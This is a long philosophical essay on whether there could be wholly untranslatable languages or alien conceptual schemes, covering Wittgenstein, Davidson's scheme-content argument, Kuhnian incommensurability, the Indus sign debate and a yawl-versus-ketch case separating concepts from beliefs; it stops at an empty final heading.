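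Wittgenstein's wood-sellers aren't a real case of unintelligible concepts, because they are fictional and there is no fact about what they think beyond what he put into the story. His example does show that we can know exactly what people do without knowing what they mean. But we fail to understand the wood-sellers only in part, since we take it for granted that they own timber, count coins and sell things. If we stopped assuming this, we would no longer have any reason to think that they had a strange concept of quantity.

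### Who are "we"?

Stroud's reading depends on the claim that the wood-sellers do not share *our* form of life. In *Wittgenstein and Idealism* (1973), a lecture at the Royal Institute of Philosophy, the British philosopher Bernard Williams asked who "we" are. He started from a remark in the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein's first book, that the limits of my language mean the limits of my world. Williams suggested that Wittgenstein's later work contains a plural version of this idea, in which the limits of our language mean the limits of our world.

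"We" could mean one group among others, such as English speakers, modern Europeans or human beings. If so, we can study a group that has another view of the world, and to some extent understand its view from ours. We can do this even with frogs. Yates, in *Are there Alternative Conceptual Frameworks?*, describes experiments at Harvard in which captive frogs lived as long as they had live insects, but starved when surrounded by dead ones. A frog's visual system responds to small things that move fast, and apparently not to things that keep still. We can say what the frog detects, what it misses and why, although we don't see the pond as it does. If we can explain a difference in this way, we have not reached the limits of our language.

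But "we" could also include everyone whose words and actions we could make sense of at all. Then any group intelligible to us would be part of "us". Williams thought that much of Wittgenstein's later work makes better sense when read this way. On this reading, we imagine the tribes to find the limits of our own way of thinking, not to learn about foreign ones. If we went past those limits, we would stop making sense of the world rather than see it differently.

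Perhaps we understand one another only because we happen to share certain interests and reactions that nobody argued us into. This possibility gives us a serious reason to think that minds without them could be totally unintelligible to us. We couldn't check whether there are any such minds by stepping outside our own outlook, because we would have to use that outlook to check. For the same reason, we can't give an example of such a mind or say what lies beyond the limit of what we can understand.

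Norman Malcolm objected in 1982 that Wittgenstein's "we" always refers to some actual human group, in contrast with another group or an imagined one. If he is right, Wittgenstein's remarks support only the ordinary kind of difference, which an investigator can study. Jonathan Lear concluded nearly the opposite, that the "we" disappears. If nobody could count as not being one of us, adding "for us" to "seven and five make twelve" adds nothing to the claim. Rogonyan, in *Wittgenstein's Disappearing Idealism*, regards readings like Williams's and Lear's as attempts to protect Wittgenstein from relativism, and discusses John McDowell's arguments against them.

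Williams later used "we" more loosely. Queloz and Krishnan, in *Williams's Debt to Wittgenstein*, quote him as saying that his "we" operates "through invitation", and does not name a group fixed in advance. He was asking readers to consider how far they thought as he did. On this usage, we discover who belongs by seeing who can accept the invitation. If someone never can, we still don't know whether they have concepts we can't understand or no concepts at all.

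### Hopi time and dephlogisticated air

Benjamin Lee Whorf, an American linguist, studied Hopi, a language of north-eastern Arizona, in the 1930s. He held that a language organizes experience, so people with the same physical evidence will form the same picture of the world only if their languages are similar or can be calibrated against each other. His main example was time. He claimed that Hopi speakers do not think of time as something that flows. Instead, he said, they distinguish what has already become manifest to the senses, which includes the past and present, from what is still becoming manifest, which includes the future and whatever is in the mind.

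Whorf's account of Hopi has not held up well. In *Hopi Time* (1983), the linguist Ekkehart Malotki recorded a great many Hopi expressions for times and durations, and psychologists have since run experiments on how far speakers of different languages differ in their concepts. Even if Whorf was right, he showed only that Hopi had no exact equivalent of one important Western concept, which would be a partial failure of translation.

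The history of science provides better evidence. In 1962, Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both began calling certain pairs of theories incommensurable. Feyerabend argued that a theory's principles help determine what its words mean. When scientists adopt a new theory that contradicts some of those principles, they give up the principles and, as a result, the old meanings.

A good example is phlogiston, a substance that many eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. In the 1770s, Joseph Priestley heated a red powder, now called mercury oxide, and collected a gas in which candles burned brilliantly. He called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air that had lost its phlogiston and so could absorb a lot of it from a flame. Antoine Lavoisier called the gas oxygen.

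| Observation | Phlogiston theory | Oxygen theory |
|---|---|---|
| A candle goes out in a closed jar | The air is full of phlogiston and can take no more | The flame has used up too much of the oxygen |
| A heated metal turns to powder | The metal gives off phlogiston | The metal combines with oxygen |
| Priestley heats the red powder | The powder takes phlogiston out of the air | The powder releases oxygen |

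Translating "phlogiston" as "lack of oxygen", as the table might suggest, would misrepresent the chemists, who believed that phlogiston was a substance contained in metals. Some of them even identified it with the gas we call hydrogen. "The substance that burning things give off" is close to what they meant, but according to oxygen theory there is no such substance, so dephlogisticated air would be air with nothing removed. Yet when Priestley said that he had breathed dephlogisticated air and that his chest felt light, he was surely talking about oxygen. Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, accepts that the old term sometimes refers to the same thing as "oxygen", although oxygen theory has no term with the same meaning.

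The translator might then choose a different modern phrase for each occasion. Kuhn objected that her readers would no longer see that, for the chemists, a single substance connected all these statements.

Still, anyone who has read this far understands roughly what phlogiston was supposed to be. Kuhn did not deny that we can understand old theories or compare them with new ones. As Yates points out, Kuhn took the word "incommensurable" from geometry. If the two equal sides of a right-angled triangle are 1 unit long, the longest side is √2 units, or about 1.41421. No unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both 1 and √2, but we can compare the two lengths as precisely as we like. Similarly, we can compare two incommensurable theories, but not point by point.

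Kuhn later called this local incommensurability. Most of the words that two such theories share keep their meanings, and translation fails only for a small group of terms that are defined through one another. Priestley and Lavoisier, for example, could agree about candles, jars and mercury. Feyerabend went further and called whole world views and forms of life incommensurable. But the scientific cases support only a partial failure of translation, and in those cases we can learn the concepts we can't translate.

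### Describing a foreign scheme in our own words

Davidson objected that Whorf and Kuhn describe foreign conceptual schemes in our own language. Whorf used English to tell his readers what Hopi sentences mean. Kuhn is "brilliant", Davidson wrote, at saying what things were like before a scientific revolution, but he says it in the language we have used since. Davidson thought the same problem applies to familiar talk of different points of view. We can make sense of them only if we can plot them on one map, and if we can do that, they are not beyond comparison. Hilary Putnam put the charge more harshly in 1981, calling it "totally incoherent" to tell us that Galileo had incommensurable notions and then describe them at length.

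Sankey imagines someone who argues in English that Hopi is untranslatable into English, and who supports this by stating in English what certain Hopi sentences mean. But stating their meaning in English is translating them. If she has stated it correctly, her conclusion is false, at least for those sentences, and if she hasn't, she has given no support for it.

Sankey accepts this reasoning but thinks it proves very little. It defeats one way of arguing for untranslatability, but leaves open whether any languages are untranslatable. Similarly, a man who says aloud that he is silent refutes himself, but this doesn't show that nobody can be silent. A defender of untranslatability could also avoid refuting herself by writing in a third language, or by arguing without stating what any of the untranslatable sentences mean. For instance, she might report that people fluent in both languages have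 tried for years to translate a certain passage and have all given up.

Sankey also denies that Kuhn and Feyerabend contradicted themselves by explaining in English the old terms they called untranslatable. He argues that the terms cannot be translated into the vocabulary of one theory, and that Davidson and Putnam mistook this for a claim about the whole of English. He does not defend Kuhn and Feyerabend by saying that they offered only rough translations, because he thinks they showed the terms to be untranslatable by explaining what the terms meant.

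Feyerabend's example of impetus shows the difference between defining a concept within a theory and explaining it in a language. Some medieval thinkers held that a stone keeps moving after it leaves the hand because the thrower has put an inner force, or impetus, into it. In Newton's mechanics, a moving stone needs no force to keep it going, so nobody can define impetus using Newton's principles. We can still explain impetus in English without contradiction, as the previous two sentences show, because English contains much more than the vocabulary of Newtonian mechanics.

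This is a good defence of Kuhn and Feyerabend, but it makes them less useful to anyone who believes in concepts that we could not understand. If ordinary English can explain both impetus and Newton's laws, neither is unintelligible to English speakers. Someone who wants to argue for unintelligible concepts has to rely on Sankey's first point, that we can't conclude anything about untranslatability itself from the failure of one way of arguing for it. They also can't give examples, if giving an example means saying in our language what the concept is.

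Putnam also worried that if we couldn't translate what other people said, we would have no grounds for regarding them as speakers or thinkers, and could see them only as animals that made noises in response to stimuli. Sankey replies, as Kuhn did, that people can understand a language without translating it. Otherwise no child could learn a first language. But this reply does not address speakers whose language we could neither translate nor learn to understand.

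### From Plutonian to English by way of Saturnian

Davidson also discusses an argument for total failure of translation that does not require anyone to describe an alien concept. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian. It might still be impossible to translate Plutonian into English. With a long enough series of languages, each translatable into the next, we could imagine one so different from English that we could translate none of it. Its speakers would then have a system of concepts altogether alien to us.

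This could not happen if every translation were perfect. If a Plutonian sentence meant exactly the same as a Saturnian one, and the Saturnian one meant exactly the same as an English one, the Plutonian and English sentences would mean the same. So the argument requires translations that are good enough but slightly inexact.

A simple model shows how the differences might add up. Suppose every language has 100 basic concepts, and two languages are close enough for acceptable translation if they share at least 90 of them. English has concepts 1 to 100, the next language has 11 to 110, and the one after that has 21 to 120. Each language shares 90 concepts with the next, but the tenth language after English has concepts 101 to 200 and shares none with English.

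The model assumes that new concepts keep replacing old ones until none are left. If every language in the series kept the same 40 concepts, perhaps because all their speakers had to eat, move about and avoid danger, even the language furthest from English would share at least those 40 with it, and translation would fail only in part. The history of English gives some reason to doubt that small changes always add up in this way. Every generation for a thousand years could talk to its parents, but most English speakers today can't read *Beowulf* without training. Scholars can still translate it, because many of the words have changed much more than the concepts. The argument shows that total failure of translation could arise by small steps, but gives no reason to think that it ever has.

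Instead of raising this objection, Davidson asked how we could recognize that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian, or anything at all. The Saturnian might tell us so, or we might take him to be telling us so. But Davidson thought we would then wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

This reply would be convincing if we had only just begun to learn Saturnian. But after thirty years of trading with the Saturnians, taking their advice and laughing at their jokes, we would hardly doubt our whole dictionary because of a surprising remark about Pluto. Suppose that a Saturnian repeatedly listens to a Plutonian and then correctly warns us, in Saturnian, that a storm is coming. This is evidence that he understands something the Plutonian says, but it also gives us an English translation of that remark, so the failure of translation is no longer total. It would remain total only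 if the Saturnian told us that the Plutonians were talking but that he could not convey any of it to us. Thomas Nagel later defended a similar possibility with the example of people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine.

If the Saturnian did tell us this, we might reasonably believe him, much as a child believes adults who say that a page of equations means something. Davidson could still object that we had no independent way to check, and that would be a good reason to be cautious about what the Saturnian tells us. But the Saturnian and the Plutonian could be having a conversation even if we couldn't confirm it.

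## Why did Davidson hold that a wholly untranslatable language makes no sense?

Davidson's remarks about the Saturnian translator answer only one argument for an untranslatable language. His main argument, from his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association in December 1973, would rule out such a language whoever told us about it. Davidson began with what he called "a very short line". Suppose visitors from Pluto exchange long streams of clicks, and linguists work on the clicks for fifty years without translating any. Their failure is some evidence that nobody could translate the clicks into our language, but it is also evidence that the clicks are not speech. According to the short line, any evidence that an activity cannot be interpreted in our language would also be evidence that it is not speech, so we may as well conclude that an activity we cannot interpret is not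 speech.

Davidson believed that a wholly untranslatable language makes no sense, but he thought it unsatisfactory to do little more than stipulate that nothing counts as a language unless we can translate it into a familiar one. Anyone who believes in alien languages can reject that rule. He wanted to reach the conclusion by argument, so he pointed out how closely speech depends on belief and intention. A man who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present himself as believing it, and it is hard to see how we could attribute so specific a belief to him without translating his words. Davidson admitted that this argument remains obscure until someone explains how translating a person's words relates to describing his beliefs. He therefore asked what people who believe in alien conceptual schemes could mean.

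### Schemes and their raw material

The idea of a conceptual scheme usually rests on a view of knowledge as having two sources, with the mind or its language supplying concepts and the world or the senses supplying the raw material to which they apply. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, traces this view to Immanuel Kant, who counted arithmetic and Euclidean geometry among the mind's contributions and thought they were the same for everyone. In the twentieth century, Rudolf Carnap allowed for several frameworks, such as one with Euclidean geometry for classical mechanics and another with a different geometry for general relativity. Allowing more than one scheme raises the question of whether some scheme might be wholly alien to ours.

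Davidson called this picture the dualism of scheme and content. By "content" he meant the raw material before anyone has applied concepts to it, not the content of a belief. He considered the dualism a third dogma of empiricism, after the two that Quine had attacked. It seems to explain how something could be a language even if we could never translate it. Plutonian would be a language because of its relation to the raw material, regardless of its relation to English. Davidson argues that this explanation fails. The numbered steps below set out his argument.

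1. A conceptual scheme is a set of languages that are translatable into one another. So a scheme wholly alien to ours would be a language of which we could translate no significant part.
2. To make sense of such a language, we need an account of what makes something a language that does not depend on our being able to translate it.
3. The accounts on offer are that a language *organises* something or that it *fits* something, where the something is either the world or experience.
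4. To organise the world or experience is to arrange the things in it, and if a language arranges things that we can pick out too, we can translate much of it.
5. To fit all possible evidence is simply to be true.
6. So an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".
7. We do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.
8. So nobody has given any sense to the idea of a wholly untranslatable language.

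Aune (1987), in *Conceptual Relativism*, instead reads Davidson's argument as supporting the claim that it is always *false* to say that some behaviour is a language, is untranslatable into ours, and has a conceptual scheme. Davidson himself says that we have found no intelligible basis for saying that schemes differ and that, for the same reason, we cannot say that all speakers share one scheme. Goldberg doubts this last point, because we can talk about the set of all possible worlds even though there is only one. If all languages are intertranslatable, we could likewise call what they share a scheme, and contrast languages with noises that are not language.

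### Are schemes languages?

Davidson identified schemes with languages because, if the two were separate, we would have to imagine a mind with its own categories using a language with its own structure, and then ask which took priority. Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, regards the identification as a basic mistake, since nobody seriously thinks that all Chinese speakers have one scheme and all English speakers another merely because their languages differ. Wang also argues that a scheme determines which statements people can make but is not itself a collection of statements. If so, a scheme cannot be true or false, and so cannot be "largely true".

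The point about Chinese is not an objection to Davidson's view, because he counted intertranslatable languages as expressing the same scheme. But he does have to reword step 6 because of the point about truth. He could say that what people state by means of a scheme has to be largely true.

Wang would resist this too. Imagine a practitioner of traditional Chinese medicine who says that excess yin in a person's spleen causes spleen pain. Wang thinks a Western doctor would regard this claim as neither true nor false, because the reasoning about yin and yang is so foreign to her that she would not know how to begin judging it. Two schemes could then differ without their users ever disagreeing about which sentences are true, because neither group would regard the other's central claims as true or false.

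The example is less clear than Wang suggests. A doctor who thinks yin doesn't exist might well call the sentence false, as most people would if told that a ghost was making the noise in the attic. Philosophers still dispute whether such sentences are false or neither true nor false. Wang also states the example in English, using words for spleens, pain and causes that both doctors understand, so it could only be a case of partial failure of translation.

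Whether two languages share a conceptual scheme also depends on how strict a translation has to be. Whorf translated a single word of Nootka, a language of Vancouver Island, as "he invites people to a feast". The parts of the word stand for boiling, its result, eating, those who eat, going for, and the grammatical third person. A closer paraphrase would be "he goes for eaters of cooked food". Whorf complained that his smoother translation split the sentence into a subject and a predicate that the original did not have.

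Aune uses this case to distinguish a weak sense of translation, in which a crude paraphrase is good enough, from a stricter one that requires the parts to correspond. By the strict standard, untranslatable languages may be fairly common, and they are not mysterious, since a person could speak fluent Nootka without being able to match it to English piece by piece. Davidson's thesis is plausible only by the weak standard. But the weaker the standard, the less we learn about two groups' concepts from being able to translate one group's language into the other's.

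Without step 1, the argument is only about languages. Even if no language is wholly untranslatable, some groups could still have different conceptual schemes. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that Davidson ruled this out only by equivocating.

### Organising a closet

Davidson compared organising the world to organising a closet, which means arranging the things in it. Someone told to organise the closet itself, but not the shoes and shirts inside, would not know what to do. Similarly, a language can organise the world only by grouping the things in it. Suppose Plutonian has one word for both rabbits and pelicans. We can say this only because we and the Plutonians both pick out rabbits and pelicans, so we can already translate a good deal of Plutonian.

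Davidson thought that saying a language organises experience would not help explain how it could be untranslatable. The experiences would have to be things like losing a button or feeling warm, and we would have to distinguish them in familiar ways. A language that organised only experiences would also have no place for knives and forks, railways or mountains.

However, people can also organise things that don't come in ready-made pieces. Surveyors can divide an empty plain into fields, and a second team might divide it along quite different lines. Davidson could answer that we can compare the two sets of fields only if we can draw both on one map. That is true, but the second team's fields would exist even if nobody had such a map.

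Sankey makes a similar objection. Davidson needed to show that we cannot find out how a language organises the world without translating it. According to Sankey, Davidson assumed this when he said that we could recognise a difference only against a background of successful translation. A person who had learned Plutonian in the way that children learn their first language would know how it groups things, whether or not she could translate it. Sankey also separates what it is to be a language from how we can tell that something is one. The phrase "a language that organises the world differently from ours" could describe Plutonian without giving us any way to recognise it. Sankey is one of several critics who accuse Davidson of assuming that a concept has no meaning without a test for applying it.

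Wang proposes that the raw material could be our ordinary experience of trees, rivers and other people, rather than something nobody has yet conceptualised. This seems sensible, and it removes the puzzle about what could be left once we take all concepts away. But two peoples who both start from experience of trees and rivers will be able to translate much of what the other says about them. Wang's proposal therefore allows for limited differences in concepts, but it doesn't support the idea of a wholly untranslatable language.

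If Sankey is right about step 4, Davidson has shown only that we could not say in English how a wholly untranslatable language organises the world, and people who believe in such languages can accept that.

### Fitting the evidence

A theory can fit all the evidence collected so far and still be false. Davidson therefore considered a theory that fits all possible evidence, past, present and future, and held that to say a theory fits perfectly is just to say that it is true. When someone says "My skin is warm", the sentence is true as long as the speaker's skin is warm. Adding that the sentence fits the facts, or fits experience, explains nothing further. If so, we can explain what an alien scheme is only in terms of truth.

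Newton's physics casts doubt on this step. Newton believed in absolute rest, but his own laws imply that no experiment could show whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Both descriptions fit all possible evidence. If Newton was right about absolute rest, at most one of them is true, so a description can fit all possible evidence and still be false. Someone who thinks the two descriptions do not really differ can still side with Davidson, but that is a substantial view about physics and evidence, and it needs its own defence.

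Aune objects that a conceptual scheme need not fit anything very well. We may want to reject an alternative scheme because it gives a mistaken picture of the world, as chemists eventually rejected phlogiston. Davidson can reasonably answer that he required a scheme to be only *largely* true. The phlogiston chemists were right about candles, jars, mercury and nearly everything else they talked about from day to day.

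Step 3 is more vulnerable. Goldberg observes that Davidson considered only two ways a scheme might be related to the world, and that there may be others neither he nor his opponents thought of. For instance, perhaps a system of sounds is a language because its users warn, promise, ask and correct one another with it. Davidson would say that we could not recognize a promise or a question without interpreting it. This may be so, but it is a new argument about recognition and does not follow from anything he said about organizing and fitting. If step 3 is false, he has shown only that two popular metaphors fail to explain what an untranslatable language would be. Goldberg thinks Davidson does not need any of this argument if his separate case against partial failure succeeds, since a language that is untranslatable throughout is also untranslatable in part.

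### Truth and translation

Step 7 rests on the work of the logician Alfred Tarski, who in the 1930s showed how to define truth for certain formal languages. To decide whether such a definition was satisfactory, Tarski used a test that he called Convention T. As Davidson states it, a satisfactory theory of truth for a language must imply, for every sentence of that language, a statement of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*". Here *s* stands for a description of the sentence, such as its words in quotation marks. If the language is English, *p* stands for the sentence itself, and otherwise for a translation of it into English. Here is one example for English and one for Spanish:

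- "Snow is white" is true in English if and only if snow is white.
- "La nieve es blanca" is true in Spanish if and only if snow is white.

Goldberg shows why translation matters with another statement: "La nieve es blanca" is true in Spanish if and only if grass is green. An "if and only if" statement is correct whenever its two sides are both true or both false. This one is also correct, since snow is white and grass is green, but we can't learn from it what the Spanish sentence means. Convention T excludes it because "grass is green" does not translate "La nieve es blanca".

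We would have nothing to write after "if and only if" for a sentence of Plutonian. Davidson thought that Convention T embodies our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth, so he concluded that we have little hope of testing for alien schemes in a way that separates truth from translation.

*Soames on Quine and Davidson*, by Byrne, reviews Scott Soames's discussion of the argument. Soames points out that Convention T has no special connection with English. Tarski required a translation into the metalanguage (the language in which someone states the theory of truth), whichever language that is. A Saturnian logician could write a theory of truth for Plutonian in Saturnian. A Plutonian logician could even write one in Plutonian, using each sentence as its own translation. Both theories could satisfy Convention T without containing a word of English. So even if we cannot separate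 truth from translation, it does not follow that every true sentence has a translation into *our* language.

Davidson said that Convention T is not a definition of truth and does not even suggest a single definition for all languages. A theory that passes the test covers one language. A theory for Spanish doesn't specify which Polish sentences are true, yet we understand that "true" means the same thing when we apply it to both languages. We must therefore know something about truth that no theory of this kind contains. Aune suggests it might be that an assertion is true if the things it is about are as the speaker asserts them to be. This account doesn't depend on translation. A student who opens a journal of advanced mathematics can believe that every theorem in it is true while understanding none of them. Davidson could reply that somebody could, at least in principle, explain the theorems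 to her, but she doesn't seem to need the explanation to understand what she believes about them.

Davidson's own method raises a further difficulty. Goldberg notes that Tarski took translation for granted and used it to define truth, whereas Davidson's radical interpreter takes truth for granted and uses it to find a translation. Sela's interpreter knew that Sela held "Tiru" true before she had any idea what it meant. To know this, she must have had some grasp of what it is for a sentence to be true in a language she had not yet translated. Perhaps she has this grasp only because she can already apply "true" to her own sentences. But once she has it, she can also apply it to Plutonian and suppose that the Plutonians are mostly right in what they say.

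Byrne gives a reason to doubt that Davidson meant to rely so heavily on Convention T. If we could make sense of a true sentence only by translating it, a single untranslatable sentence would be as impossible as a wholly untranslatable language. Davidson could then have dismissed partial failure of translation in one line, but he gave a separate argument against it.

Step 7 is the weakest part of the argument, and the conclusion depends on it. Without it, someone who believes in Plutonian can explain that she means the Plutonians make statements to one another, most of which are true, and we could not translate any of them. This may be false, and we may never have good reason to believe it, but it makes sense.

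### Recognizing a language without translating it

Byrne proposes a more charitable reading, on which Davidson was asking how we could *find out* that a language was wholly untranslatable. Suppose the Saturnians produce strings of symbols, apparently systematically, and we cannot translate any of them. To believe that these strings belong to an untranslatable language, we would have to know that they mean something. We can't ask the Saturnians, because we understand nothing they say. We might try to show that one of the strings is true, since a true string must mean something. But if we can show this only by completing the sentence "This string is true if and only if ...", we have translated it. Byrne considers the argument too sketchy to be convincing, since there may be other ways to confirm that a language is untranslatable.

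Mantykoski (2006), in *Untranslatable Languages*, defends Davidson along similar lines. If an interpreter found no regular connections between the supposed speakers' noises, the rest of their behaviour and their surroundings, she would have no evidence that the noises were more than random. If she did find such connections, she could start to translate. Davidson's later work gives a reason to expect them wherever there is thought. Routledge's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) explains that, on his view, what a belief is about depends on what normally causes it. An interpreter looks for something that causes both the speaker's utterance and her own response, and takes the utterance to be about that. This works for Sela and the rain. It is less clear what the interpreter should do if Plutonians mostly click about changes that she cannot sense and has never thought of building an instrument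 to detect.

Mantykoski also considers creatures whose way of communicating we could not learn even in principle, an idea suggested by Timothy Williamson's story of superintelligent Martians. He replies that they would be using a "superlanguage", which is entirely different from a language. This reply seems to bring back the rule that Davidson was trying to replace with an argument.

Sankey thinks that we often recognize a language without translating it. People can tell that a message is in code before anyone has broken the code, and travellers recognize the local language when they hear it, even if they don't understand a word. The history of archaeology supports him. From about 1900, scholars correctly took the marks on certain clay tablets from Crete to be writing, but nobody could read them until Michael Ventris deciphered the script, now known as Linear B, in 1952. But the language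 turned out to be an early form of Greek, so the case shows only that we can recognize a language we have *not yet* translated, while the short line is about languages that we *could not* translate. The scholars also knew that the people who made the tablets were human beings with neighbours who could write, and we would have no such background knowledge about the visitors from Pluto.

### The Indus signs

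Symbols that may not be writing provide a better test. The Indus civilisation flourished from about 2600 to 1900 BCE in what is now Pakistan and north-western India. It left some 4,000 inscriptions, mostly on seals, tablets and pottery. They average about five signs, and the longest on a single surface has 17. Nobody has found a translation of any inscription into a known language. Scholars long assumed that the signs were writing, but in 2004 Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that they were religious or political symbols that did not represent speech.

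In 2009 Rajesh Rao and his colleagues replied with statistics. They measured conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the next sign given the current one. The formula is H = −Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ *p*(*y*|*x*), where *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share of neighbouring pairs in which *y* follows *x*, and *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the sign after *x* is *y*. The entropy would be 0 bits if each sign always had the same successor, and 3 bits if each had eight equally likely successors. Rao's team found that the Indus signs fell in the same range as several known languages, between completely rigid sequences and completely random ones.

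Nair (2026), in *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?*, calculated an uncertainty of 3.23 bits from 1,916 different inscriptions, equivalent to a choice between about nine equally likely signs. When Nair shuffled the signs within each inscription, the average rose to 4.61 bits, or about 24 equally likely signs, and none of 1,000 shuffles produced a value as low as the real one. So the order of the signs matters, but order also matters in many things besides language. Even *Statistical analysis of the Indus script using n-grams* (2009), which found that particular signs regularly begin and end texts, concluded that this could not establish that the script encodes a natural language.

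Sproat, in *Ancient Symbols, Computational Linguistics, and the Reviewing Practices* (2010), called the entropy measure useless for telling writing from other symbols. He generated sequences in which some signs were much more common than others but no sign influenced the next, and they gave much the same result as the Indus signs. He also pointed to the symbols of gods on Mesopotamian boundary stones. These are pictures, often arranged in a line and sometimes joined together, as in many scripts, but we know they were not writing.

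Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2010), in *Entropy, the Indus Script, and Language*, answered that they had never offered entropy as proof. They compared it to glimpsing stripes in a jungle, which make a tiger more likely even though the animal might be a zebra. They also listed other features that the Indus signs share with scripts, such as a regular direction, small marks added to signs, use on many kinds of object, and a different ordering of signs in inscriptions found abroad. They thought it would be highly unusual for symbols that were not writing to have all of these features.

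Raghavendra (2026), in *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, tested this kind of reasoning by inventing a system of symbols called SIGIL. Its 3,000 main texts record things like dedications to gods, people's offices and entitlements to goods in an imaginary administration. Each text has a meaning, which Raghavendra stored beside it, but no sign stands for a sound or a word. SIGIL was much like the Indus signs in its entropy, its sign frequencies, and which signs begin and end texts. The texts from an imaginary trading outpost also differed from the rest in the way Rao's team had observed in Indus inscriptions found abroad.

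Raghavendra then tried to read SIGIL as if it were writing. A computer program assigned a letter to each sign and searched for assignments that would turn the texts into dictionary words. It could read 83% of the texts as English, 88% as Sanskrit and 68% as Tamil. When the program worked out the letters from some of the texts and applied them to others, the figures fell to 74%, 61% and 44%, still far above the 6% to 9% that random assignments achieved. All three readings are spurious, so being able to turn signs into dictionary words is poor evidence that they encode a language. Davidson's interpreter would also check whether people used the signs when her translations of them were true, which nobody can do for a civilisation that disappeared almost four thousand years ago.

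Both sides in this dispute accept a point that favours Davidson. Sproat holds that only a verifiable decipherment could definitively show that the signs are writing, and Rao and colleagues hold that without one nobody can prove either view. But Davidson's short line was about evidence of any kind, including evidence that falls far short of proof. If some feature turned up much more often in languages than in other symbol systems, finding it in the Indus signs would be evidence of language, even if we never read them. Sproat complains that nobody has collected enough ancient symbol systems to discover whether there is such a feature. Raghavendra also allows that there might be one, since a single invented system cannot show how common such systems are. Nair compared the inscriptions with two kinds of computer-generated symbols, one modelled on heraldry and the other on administrative codes,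 and neither matched them on every measure. Further research could fill the remaining gaps, so they do not show that evidence of this sort is impossible.

The dispute is also narrower than Davidson's question. Linguists call signs writing only if they represent a spoken language. SIGIL is not writing in this sense, but its texts have content that Raghavendra can state in English. If the Indus signs turned out to be emblems of gods and offices, they could still have content, and we might learn what it was.

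With living speakers we could do more than count signs. Suppose we let one of the visitors from Pluto see which of twenty boxes contains food. It clicks through a wall to a second visitor, who goes straight to the right box, and this happens in hundreds of trials. We would have excellent evidence that the clicks carry information, but we could also start a dictionary by noting which clicks went with which box. Even if the clicks never repeated, as in a cipher with a new key for every message, we could still say that the first visitor used each message to tell the second where the food was. An experimenter who wanted to show that the visitors were talking, without learning anything about what they said, would have to rely on patterns in the clicks alone. At present, no one can determine from patterns alone whether the Indus signs are writing.

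## Can a difference in concepts be told apart from a difference in beliefs?

Davidson thought that a total failure of translation made no sense, but he accepted that translation often partly fails. English speakers can follow most of what the phlogiston chemists wrote but get stuck on a few words. Partial failure seems to support the idea of different concepts better, because we can use the part we understand to explain the part we don't. Davidson agreed that we can be clear about such breakdowns when they are local enough, but he denied that they give us a firm distinction between people who think with different concepts and people who merely hold different opinions.

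### The handsome yawl

Ketches and yawls are sailing boats with two masts, the shorter one behind. The rear mast is in front of the rudder post on a ketch and behind it on a yawl. Davidson imagines that a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, in which case he has a false belief about the boat. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, Davidson thinks it more plausible that he saw exactly where the mast was and made no mistake about the boat, but does not use "yawl" quite as you do.

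Davidson held that an interpreter who hears a strange remark can adjust her view of either the speaker's meaning or his beliefs, and that this remains true when much more is at stake. Suppose some foreigners reject a sentence. We may be inclined to credit them with a different conceptual scheme if we translate it by one that everybody in our own community takes for granted, but another translation may leave only a difference of opinion. Davidson concluded that neither the evidence nor any general principle can compel us to call the difference one of beliefs rather than concepts.

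A change of vocabulary doesn't settle the question either. Davidson imagined himself as Minister of Scientific Language, ordering people to stop talking about emotions, thoughts and intentions and to talk about bodily states instead. A man who obeys may have given up the old concepts, or he may say "my adrenaline is up" whenever he would once have said "I am afraid", and mean the same by it. Davidson suggested that Kuhn's scientists, who supposedly live in different worlds before and after a revolution, might likewise be "only words apart".

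### A hundred boats

Suppose Nora and Tom walk round a harbour with 100 two-masted boats, and each says which ones are yawls. Nora, who goes by the position of the rear mast, counts 30 yawls and 70 ketches. Tom counts the same 30 yawls plus 8 boats that Nora calls ketches, so they agree about the other 92. Either Tom has the same concept as Nora and made 8 errors, or he has a different concept and made none.

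An interpreter who only wanted Tom to be right as often as possible would say that he has a different concept, whatever his answers were. Any set of answers about 100 boats divides them into yawls and others, so she could always find a concept that fits his answers perfectly. If Tom's 8 boats had nothing in common except that he saw them through fog, we could still credit him with the concept of being one of those 38 boats, but that concept would not help us predict what he would say about the next boat.

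Now suppose that the 8 boats all have unusually short rear masts, like Nora's 30 yawls and unlike the other 62 ketches. Eight careless slips would be very unlikely to fall on exactly these boats, since there are about 9.4 billion ways to choose 8 ketches out of 70. Tom is evidently classifying the boats by the height of the rear mast.

This still leaves two explanations. By "yawl", Tom may mean a two-masted boat with a short rear mast. Or he may mean what Nora means, but wrongly believe that short rear masts always stand behind the rudder post, which he can't easily see from the quay. If so, he made 8 errors, all because of one false belief. Both explanations fit all 100 answers, so Nora needs further tests.

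| Test | If Tom has Nora's concept and a false belief | If Tom has a different concept |
|---|---|---|
| Correction: Nora rows him round one of the 8 boats and points out the rudder post | He says that it is a ketch after all | He says that he can see the rudder post, and that the boat is a yawl |
| Explanation: she asks what makes a boat a yawl | He mentions where the mast stands, and perhaps adds that a short mast is a good clue | He mentions the height of the mast |
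| New cases: she shows him 10 boats with a tall rear mast behind the rudder post and 10 with a short one in front of it, all with the post in plain view | He calls the first 10 yawls | He calls the second 10 yawls |

The new cases are especially informative because the two explanations predict opposite answers for every boat. If Tom means a boat with a short rear mast, he and Nora will disagree about all 20, although they agreed about 92% of the boats in the harbour. They agreed so often there because most boats with short rear masts also had them behind the rudder post. Two people who only talked about such boats might never discover that they used the word differently.

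### How far evidence can settle it

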